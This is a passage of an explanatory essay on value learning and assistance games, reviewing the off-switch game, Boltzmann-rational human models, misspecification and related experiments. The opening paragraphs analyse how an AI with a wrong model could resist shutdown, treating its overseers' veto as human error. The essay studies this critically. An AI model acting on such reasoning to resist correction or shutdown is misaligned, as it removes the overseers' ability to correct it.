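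Let U be the value of the AI's whole plan of staying on, learning and then acting, compared with shutting down. A rational human who knows U will veto the plan only if U is negative, so an AI with a correct model will accept the veto. The AI will resist only if it believes the human has misjudged the plan, and it may well believe this. The people trying to shut it down are afraid that it will end up with the wrong values, but its own model defines the values it ends up with as right, so it will treat their fear as an ordinary human error.

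In reply to Russell's point about caution, Yudkowsky said that an AI doesn't need to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting. This is true in the off-switch example, where a robot that thinks the human errs 10% of the time should wait only while the chance of harm is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. A robot with a good model will usually be right when its estimate drops below that threshold, but a bad model may bring the estimate below it because the robot has confidently learned something false.

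After 100 days of Bob's smoking record, the learner puts the probability that he would rather not smoke at well under one in a million. Suppose it were about to buy him cigarettes and he reached for the off switch. Even if it put the chance of him pressing the wrong button at only one in a thousand, it would infer that he was probably making a mistake.

Russell also replied that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final utility function gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be far better off than without the AI. This is true if the 0.1% measures lost value. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI whose function is only 0.1% different would resist correction just as firmly, which is also true but matters much less if the function is that good. But the theorems of Skalse and Abate and of Hong and colleagues give little reason to expect errors that small,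 unless the designer can rule out most of the candidate reward functions in advance.

Alexander didn't say who was right, but thought that Russell and Yudkowsky really disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. Yudkowsky was right if it could, and Russell if not. This seems a fair account. The question is about misspecification, and the mathematics of deference doesn't resolve it.

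### The regress

A natural response is to make the machine uncertain about the behavioural model too. The designer lists several behavioural models m, gives each a probability, and lets the machine learn which is correct along with the reward function R. After observing some behaviour D, the machine computes

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Σₘ P(m | R) P(D | m, R)

The weighted sum over models gives the probability of the behaviour for each reward function, so it is itself a behavioural model. It is more complicated than the model it replaces, but the designer has still fixed the list of models, their starting weights and their predictions. If the true process isn't on the list, the machine can still become confident in a wrong model. Adding a prior over lists of models produces another sum of the same kind, and so does every further level.

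Astral Codex Ten describes this as having "kicked the can up a meta-level". Designers no longer have to specify a person's preferences by hand, but they still have to specify the right rules for finding them.

In the off-switch game, making the robot uncertain about the human's reliability as well as their preferences may do little, because a single decision depends only on the average error rate. Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to never err or to err 80% of the time. Waiting is worth 8 with the first kind of person and −1.6 with the second, which averages 3.2. Waiting was worth the same when the robot was sure of a 40% error rate, so it again acts without waiting.

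The layer becomes useful if the robot can find out whether the person it is dealing with is reliable. It would then wait for a reliable person and act without waiting for an unreliable one, which is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, compared with 4 for acting at once. The robot could test the person with questions whose answers it already knows, much as Kőszegi and Rabin use bets with a known best choice to diagnose the gambler's fallacy. But then it has to assume that people who are reliable on the test questions are also reliable on the real ones. Bob might answer every question about trains and restaurants correctly and still be unable to refuse a cigarette.

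A machine can avoid some of these problems if it has a source of information about the reward besides human behaviour. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly while the human's preferences change. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Earlier methods, including AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that plays a building game with a partner, had worked well in tests but had no such guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

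The assistant in this model doesn't need to know how the human's preferences produce their actions, because it sees the reward at the end of each round. Assuming it can see the reward is reasonable when the reward is something like a completed delivery, but when the reward is how well someone's life is going, observing it is the hard part. If the assistant sees a rating instead, it needs a model of how people give ratings. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, which is itself a model of human behaviour.

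### What a wider class of models gains

The regress argument proves that some assumption always remains, but there are good reasons to think the remaining assumption is often less dangerous than the one it replaced.

Russell used an analogy to answer the charge that his approach only postpones the problem. If someone asks for the square root of a number with a trillion digits, writing down an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is real progress, even though it doesn't give the answer directly. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone knows a rule that works. The two problems also differ in that anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but there is no comparable way to check a claim about what somebody wants.

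Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this more directly. If a robot's model includes unnecessary features, it still contains the true model as a special case, so the robot eventually learns the right weights and obeys more in the meantime. A robot whose model has too few features never learns the right weights, so it's much better to include too many features than too few. More generally, widening a class of models keeps the true model if it was already included and may add it if it wasn't.

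Bob's learner would benefit in the same way from a term for craving, which would give an assistant a reason to ask him before buying cigarettes. To add the term, the designer only has to think of cravings as a possibility, which is a lot easier than knowing how strong Bob's cravings are, or even whether he has any.

Still, a broad posterior keeps a machine asking only while its model implies that the answers are informative. If the model also allows that Bob's craving may affect what he says, his answer may reduce the machine's uncertainty very little, and the machine could remain uncertain yet not wait for him. A machine that considers every conceivable explanation of its owner's behaviour may also be of little practical use. Carey points out that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, each of which could leave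 something out.

A designer who widens the class is more likely to include the truth, and the machine asks more questions in the meantime. But this protects people only from mistakes the designer imagined. The faulty robot in Carey's game shows that general uncertainty does little about mistakes outside that range.

### Whether people have utility functions

Every model so far assumes there is a correct U for the machine to be uncertain about. One key assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list is that the human acts, at least probabilistically, according to a utility function. A machine can spread its probability over billions of these functions and still assign none to the possibility that the person doesn't have one.

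Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes this objection to assistance games. He calls the assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice" and thinks it is false. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which implies that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. If Berlin is right, neither is true of some pairs of outcomes.

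Suppose that a woman can't decide between moving abroad for a job and staying near her elderly father. An extra £100 a year in salary wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two options were exactly equal for her, and she doesn't think this shows she has failed to notice which is better. A machine that assumes a utility function has to interpret her hesitation as a lack of information or as random error. The second interpretation is more worrying because, in the off-switch calculation, a machine has less reason to wait for someone who seems to make a lot of mistakes. It might therefore consult her least on the questions she has the strongest claim to decide for herself.

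The usual technical answer is to keep several objectives separate and leave some options unranked, much as Bernheim and Rangel's P* does. Spizzirri considers this an improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually act. It then has to weigh the objectives against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which he says doesn't scale.

Berlin's view is influential but contested, and the objection is weaker in some cases than in others. The off-switch argument works well enough when a robot is about to knock over a vase, because it doesn't take a complete ranking of human values to know that the owner would rather the robot stopped. People also have to choose between incommensurable things, and they manage to live with the results. A machine that left such choices to them could be quite useful, but it would need to recognise them, and an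 ordinary assistance game can't represent the difference between a person who is torn and one who is confused.

Spizzirri's target is narrower than his title suggests. He does not object to specifying values, but thinks it becomes dangerous when the specification stops changing in response to the people it governs. Assistance games are hard to classify by this test because the machine keeps updating its estimate of θ as it learns, while the set of possible θs and the rule connecting them to behaviour stay as the designer set them.

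## Experiments on how people's choices depart from the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes. Bob's smoking showed what can happen when mistakes lean in one direction, so it matters which kind people make. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, briefly defends the model, arguing that people do err more often when two options are close in value and that this probably explains why the model works well enough to dominate the safety training of language models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from rationality as uniform noise, while cognitive biases are systematic. Both could be right, since people may make the random mistakes the model describes and also be biased.

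### What the model forbids

A single set of choice frequencies can't contradict the Boltzmann model, which fitted Bob's record perfectly. To test the model, an experimenter needs two situations between which something must stay the same if the model is correct.

One such test uses irrelevant information. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each option depends only on β and the options' values, so a fact that affects neither can't change how often people choose each option. A distracting fact might make people more careless and so lower β, but that would only move a 70% majority for tea closer to 50%, and no change in β could turn it into a majority for coffee.

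The other test adds a third option. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing a over b are

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β Q(a)) / exp(β Q(b)) = exp(β (Q(a) − Q(b)))

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, because the sum over all the options cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Luce's more general rule has the same property, and *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out his theorem that no other rule does, provided every option has some chance of being chosen.

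Suppose that a customer likes tea and coffee equally and orders each half the time. The café then starts serving the same coffee in blue cups as well as white ones. The model now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of a third, so tea drops from a half to a third. A real customer would more likely decide between tea and coffee first and then take either cup, which gives tea a half and each cup of coffee a quarter. The odds of tea against coffee in a white cup have then gone from 1:1 to 2:1, whereas under the model they would stay at 1:1 for any β. A learner that uses the model will infer from these orders that she prefers tea by ln 2, the same spurious 0.69 as in the taxi example. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and the psychologist Amos Tversky later attributed the effect to the similarity of the options, as *A model of discrete choice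 based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) recounts.

### Anchors, gambles and tedious work

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ran the best-known test with irrelevant information, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed business students several products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked each student to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay, under rules that gave them a reason to be honest. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

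Nearly all the students still priced the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, so their rankings were sensible even though the anchors distorted their prices. A learner could recover those rankings from one student's offers but badly misjudge how much the student valued each item. Whether the bias is random across people depends on whether they share an anchor. Social security digits differ from person to person, so the anchors behave like noise across a large class. If every customer in a shop saw the same inflated "original price", it would bias their valuations in the same direction.

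Gambles provide another test. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million

Let u(x) be the value of prize x, with u(nothing) = 0. If people value a gamble at its average utility, the value of A exceeds that of B by 0.11 u($1m) − 0.10 u($5m), and the value of C exceeds that of D by the same amount. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts that as many people will choose A over B as choose C over D, whatever they think $5 million is worth. But many people choose A over B and D over C.

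Slovic and Tversky gave this problem to 29 students in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), along with written arguments for and against the principle that rules out choosing A and D together. Most of the students violated the principle, and few changed their minds after reading the arguments. This makes it harder to call the pattern a mistake, because people usually want to correct a mistake once someone points it out.

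People's choices also change as the moment of acting approaches. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had students in Berkeley divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose a split in advance and then again when the first date arrived. When choosing in advance, they assigned about 9% more work to the first date than when choosing on the day. The usual models, which assume a constant discount rate, can't explain this shift, because bringing both dates closer by the same amount doesn't change which split is best at a constant rate. The students were much more consistent about money, which suggests that a learner could find almost no inconsistency in someone's financial decisions and still be wrong about how they plan their week.

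### Two more paths on the right

None of these experiments involved a robot. The duplicated cup is only a thought experiment, but Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the same problem on people choosing paths across a grid. The stated criteria were path length and avoiding an obstacle, but some people might also like going left. To check for this, the researchers first gave one group a choice between two mirror-image paths of equal length, and 47.5% went left. (A third path ran through the obstacle to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.) A different group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand path.

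The Boltzmann model predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. To explain the difference, a learner using that model would have to infer that people value the left path above each right-hand path by ln(0.41/0.197), or about 0.73, although the first group very slightly preferred the right.

Bobu and colleagues propose a model that divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is, so that near-copies share their probability. It predicts 47.5% for the second group, which is consistent with the observed 41%. But this group had only 37 people, and the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 56%. The experiment is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but rather weak evidence for any particular replacement. The problem is probably common in robotics, because an arm's possible movements form a continuum in which some have many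 more near-copies than others.

### Total reward or regret

The Boltzmann model can also fail by misspecifying what people compare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often watch two short clips of behaviour and say which is better. Researchers usually assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare the total reward collected within each clip.

Suppose that a van loses 1 unit for every step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but almost anyone would prefer the van that is getting somewhere. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people compare regret instead. When actions have certain outcomes,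 the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the van could still collect from that point. The van that approaches its destination has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the one that drives away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. People still choose by the exponential rule in this model, but with regret in place of total reward.

To test whether a total-reward model or a regret model better fits people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and the final dataset had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The researchers scored each model by its average log loss on judgements held back from fitting,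 where lower is better. The regret model scored 0.57 and the total-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

The total-reward model typically gave a probability of about 54% to the answer a person actually gave, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model describes people's answers better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even so, with fewer than about 100 judgements, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model, though both always did with 180 or more. These results include a second batch of judgements that the researchers collected specifically to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model produced a van that drove worse than one moving at random.

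Knox and colleagues could compute V only because they had set the rewards themselves. They also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, because they interpreted that preference as misunderstanding or inattention. That's a sensible way to clean up the data, but it means they couldn't have found anyone who understood the game and had a different goal.

What happens if people judge by regret and the learner assumes total reward? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the learner ends up with an estimate of

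A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and treats it as the reward. This quantity, called the advantage, is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for all others. If the estimate is perfect, the confusion does no harm. The most a machine can collect from any situation is then zero, so no future reward is worth a sacrifice now, and choosing the action with the highest immediate score is also the best long-term plan.

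Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally. This level matters a great deal in a task that ends when the van arrives. A four-step lap of the block wastes four steps, so its correct scores add up to −4. If every score is 1.5 too high, the lap earns 4 × 1.5 − 4 = 2, so the van can keep raising its total by circling for ever and has no incentive to deliver anything. If every score is even 0.1 too low, carrying on always lowers the total, so the van has an incentive to end the task even where it would do better to carry on indefinitely.

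In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in only 75. In 73 of these, the direction of the change depended, as predicted, on whether the best available loop had a positive or negative score. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each clip brings the scores closer to the right level but doesn't remove the bias. So the wrong model is often harmless, which helps to explain why methods based on total reward have done so well, and it occasionally gives a machine an arbitrary reason to stop or to keep going. (Another response, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), is to get people to judge the way the model assumes.)

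### Cautious drivers and stable towers

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which was the better choice. Most also stopped when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating was better on average.

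A Boltzmann model can't explain why a majority chose the worse option in the second result, because β is never negative and so the better option always has at least an even chance of being chosen. Freedman's defence of the model applies only partly. People erred when the options were close in value, and they chose correctly 93% of the time when the options were far apart. But in the close cases they leaned towards the cautious option, which random error doesn't predict.

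Kwon and colleagues tested an alternative called cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It replaces each gain R with R^α (where α is at most 1), gives losses a separate weight, and exaggerates small probabilities. In this model, people then follow the exponential rule using these distorted values.

They used this model in a second task, where a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 on average. In an online survey of 50 people, most preferred the stable tower. The prospect-theory model fitted their answers far better, but this was almost guaranteed. The researchers fitted several parameters to what was essentially one percentage, then scored the model on the same answers.

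The laboratory study is more convincing. Ten people built towers with the robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot expected them to maximise average points, it kept reaching for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, it got in the way less and the pair finished sooner.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes from such failures that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour. This is slightly too strong, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that the model still identifies the best action as long as people choose that action most often, however strange their other choices are. But if the tower builders wanted to maximise their average points, they didn't meet even this condition.

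It isn't clear that people who chose the stable tower were making a mistake. They gave up an average of one point per tower. Someone whose satisfaction grows as points^0.95 would value the stable tower at 17.2 and the unstable one at 16.6, and would be right to play safe. Others may dislike watching a tower fall over. The stable tower is suboptimal because the experimenters told the laboratory participants to earn as many points as possible. Whether the choice is a mistake doesn't matter for a robot that only has to reach for the right cup, but a robot meant to help people get what they want should talk them out of the stable tower if it is a mistake and help them build it if it isn't.

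### Simulated people are too tidy

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test learning methods on demonstrations from a trained program, sometimes with random errors added. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) examined whether these are a fair substitute for human demonstrations. The study trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations under different settings. Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, had demonstrations from both people and programs.

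The best settings for the learning system depended on whether the demonstrator was a person or a program. For instance, giving the system information about the demonstrator's actions, as well as the resulting positions, generally helped with a program and hurt with a person. This comparison is indirect and covers only two tasks, but Orsini and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. One is that people pause to think, so in some situations their most common action is to do nothing. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that doing nothing was best in those situations. People could also decide for themselves when they had finished, and might stop before the door was fully open. The official reward was highest when the door was fully open, so they were evidently not trying to maximise exactly that reward.

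Simulated people can earn about the same average reward as real people and still make different mistakes. In one task in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), demonstrations from people earned an average reward of 12.3 and synthetic ones 13.1. The paper still calls real data essential because synthetic data may never capture the kinds of mistakes real users make.

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor will probably check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anybody's motivation may fade over a long session. Even B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates irrational feedback, isn't based on human data or research on cognitive biases. Lindner and El-Assady's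 position paper reports no new experiments and consists mostly of open questions. They acknowledge that more realistic models will probably make learning harder, which is the main reason researchers use simple ones.

### Language models that expect people to be rational

A designer might hope to avoid writing a behavioural model by using a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking several language models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people.

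When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "pick the gamble with the higher average payoff". People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. Part of this difference arises because the rule gives a yes or no for each problem while the human data are percentages, so even perfect Boltzmann choosers would have a correlation below 1. But GPT-4o's predictions also had a correlation of just 0.61 with people's actual choices. Bigger models predicted more rational choices. The correlation with the rule was 0.57 for the smaller version of Llama 3 and 0.80 for the larger. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to the human choices.

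Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and in some problems GPT-4-Turbo's predictions seemed not to depend on the probabilities. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 of another person's choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian learner that assumes Boltzmann choices. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the agreement was lower, at 0.87.

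So people don't choose as the Boltzmann model predicts, but they interpret one another's choices as if they did. The experiment can't show whether these interpretations were wrong, because the choices were invented and didn't reflect any real person's preferences. But it does suggest that human review is a weak safeguard when a language model misreads someone's preferences by assuming they are more rational than they are, because a person who checks the model's reasoning will probably agree with it.

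## Simulations of inference with a wrong behavioural model

In a simulation, the researcher chooses a reward function and a bias, generates behaviour from them, and gives the learner only the behaviour. The researcher can then measure how wrong the inferred preferences are by comparing the learner's answer with the original reward function. Experiments with people can show that a behavioural model predicts choices badly, but they rarely allow this comparison because nobody has an independent record of what the participants want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people doesn't solve this problem, since experimenters who misunderstand the biases behind the answers will stay mistaken about the true preferences. Experimenters also can't assign someone a bias, and real people have several at once.

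### Nine days to write a paper

In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows how much working lowers her utility and has to infer R.

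A rational person does the task on the first day if R is well above 1, because waiting only adds to the penalty. If R is below 1, she never does it. Alice waits until the ninth day to do it.

One learner assumes that Alice is rational apart from random errors, whose size it also has to infer. After six days of waiting, it gives a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she works on the last day, its estimate of R jumps back almost to its prior. No rational person would wait eight times and then work, so the learner infers that Alice was choosing more or less at random all along. Tossing a coin each morning would have only a 1 in 512 chance of producing this record, but it is the best explanation this learner has, and coin tosses carry no information about R.

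A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. This learner never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

Some invented numbers show why. Let k be 1 and R be 2.5, let the reward arrive the day after she works, and ignore the tiny penalty. The two options then look like this to Alice:

working today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25  working tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

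Alice decides to work tomorrow. If she doesn't foresee that she will make the same comparison then, she puts the task off every day until the ninth, when she must do it or lose the reward. With this discounting, every R between 2 and 3 produces the same record. So Alice may value the task more than twice as much as she dislikes doing it, yet an assistant that relied on the first learner could reasonably delete it from her calendar on day seven.

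Last-minute work doesn't always reveal a bias. A task may be harder on some days than others, and a consistent person may wait, hoping for an easier day. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) study people whose payoff from finishing varies in this way. They prove that if the probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of bias towards the present, including none, some distribution of payoffs fits the record of when people finish.

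In one example, the simulated person has no present bias. The analyst knows her exact probability of finishing in each of five periods and the mean and spread of her payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The analyst then estimates how much weight she gives to everything after today, which should be 100%. The estimate is 82% if the analyst assumes a normal distribution and about 56% with another common distribution, and the fit is nearly perfect in both cases.

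In a similar simulation, *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) found bias where there was none. It fitted a standard model with constant learning rates to the behaviour of agents that learn by Bayes' rule. The fitted model showed a bias towards good news and towards confirming evidence, although the agents had neither. A Bayesian's learning slows as evidence accumulates, and a model with constant rates can't represent this slowing, so it appeared as bias instead. A designer who stops assuming that people are rational and assumes a particular bias can therefore make the opposite mistake, attributing the bias to people who don't have it. Alice's second learner is safer because it allows for both possibilities.

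### Temptation and closed shops

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its subjects walk around a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop.

One walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. Someone who just wanted donuts would probably have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer to the starting point. The walker's path makes sense for a naive hyperbolic discounter, who sets out for the café without expecting to be tempted. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If the learner assumes this walker is naive, it infers that they value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts when passing the shop.

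In three trips, the same walker ends up with donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A learner whose model of the walker leaves out time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allows for time inconsistency, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café.

A false belief could also explain the walker's route. If the noodle shop on the long route is closed, the walker may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner considers both this explanation and temptation, and when it assumes the walker has a strong prior belief that the shop is open, it also infers that they like noodles.

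Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. They showed 120 people the walker choosing the café on earlier trips, then asked them to rate possible explanations for the two routes. These judges gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. Other judges wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips, and their three most common kinds matched the learner's top three. In the case with three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the walker preferred the café, close to the learner's 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

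In the experiment with sweets that Liu and colleagues used, people interpreted one another's choices much as a Boltzmann learner would. The judges here explained choices by more than random error when the scene suggested temptation or a mistaken belief. Their judgements make the learner's inferences plausible but don't show that those inferences are correct, and Evans and colleagues themselves want alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

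People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats apparent mistakes as sensible actions given false beliefs about how the controls work, and estimates those beliefs from behaviour. In simulations and a study with 12 people, this method inferred more accurately what users were trying to do.

### Options the person never considered

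A shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives this example and reports simulations of what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had.

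If the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied the cases where the choice is on the list and nothing looks amiss. They sorted these cases by whether the best option was open to the person and by how the robot's list differed from the real one. For each class, they ran six random pairs of lists in four grids containing lava and a goal:

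| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

Regret is the loss compared with a robot that had the right list, so a negative number means the wrong list happened to help. The median regret was zero in every class because the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

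Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other. The person picks the same best option from either list, so swapping the real list with the one the robot assumes turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when each list is equally likely to be the real one, though a particular robot with the wrong list may still do badly.

The worst inferences come in B3, where a person picks the better of two poor options and the robot assumes they picked the worst of several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person has only two routes, both 30 steps long, one with 12 squares of lava and the other with 13. Each step lowers their reward by 0.1 and each square of lava lowers it by 0.5, so they take the route with 12. The robot assumes they could also have taken a route with 20 steps and 8 squares of lava, or one with 25 steps and 5 squares, and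 it doesn't account for the route they rejected.

Under the true reward function, the three routes on the robot's list are worth −9, −6 and −5. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the person a 1.3% chance of choosing the route they chose. If every sign in the reward function is reversed, so that the person enjoys both walking and lava, the chance is 94%. One demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of the reversed reward function against the true one by about 71. Adding the rejected route to the robot's list would reduce this factor to about 28, because the robot would then take into account that the person had passed up a chance of more lava.

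Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is good advice if the robot might otherwise overlook the options a person rejected. It doesn't help with the peanuts, where the robot goes wrong because its list is too long. To avoid that error, the robot would need to know what the shopper noticed.

A mistake about which options a person considered can also be very natural. In another simulation, the person assumed, as most people would, that a demonstration had to end at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. It inferred a very inaccurate reward function and lost 0.67 compared with a robot that had the correct list of options.

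### A short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided that the learner knows the person's bias.

Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to merge into another lane, and had a learner infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally at low weights but goes off the road to overtake when the weight is high enough. The learner was scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true weight. A learner that spread its probability evenly over the four weights would score 1.386. The learner scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver and 0.690 with the short-sighted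 one, which is about as good as narrowing the four weights down to two.

Random mistakes can also be informative. A perfectly rational customer who prefers tea always orders it, no matter how strong the preference is. A Boltzmann customer sometimes orders coffee, but less often when the preference for tea is stronger, so the frequency of these mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

Chan and colleagues also created 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave simulated people various biases, including optimism, an illusion of control and short-sightedness. At the right strength, every bias except one (a distorted sense of gains and losses) let the learner infer more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. This shows that a bias can help the learner, but gives little evidence about whether people's actual biases are at the right strength.

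The learner in these tests knew the bias exactly. When it instead assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had kept its prior. With 64 equally likely candidates, the prior has a log loss of 4.2, while a learner that becomes confident in the wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9.

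In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes they compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much or more. The person's short-sightedness therefore misleads this learner, although it would have helped a learner with the correct model of the person.

The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the Boltzmann learner. So did one that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' gridworld results, where small divergences between the person and the model led to small errors. Learning the bias from data is harder, and an earlier trial by Shah and colleagues found very little benefit from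 it. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to gain from it, rather than merely avoid harm.

### People who may or may not be teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot did better when it assumed that the human anticipated how it would interpret each move. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the human isn't thinking about the robot at all.

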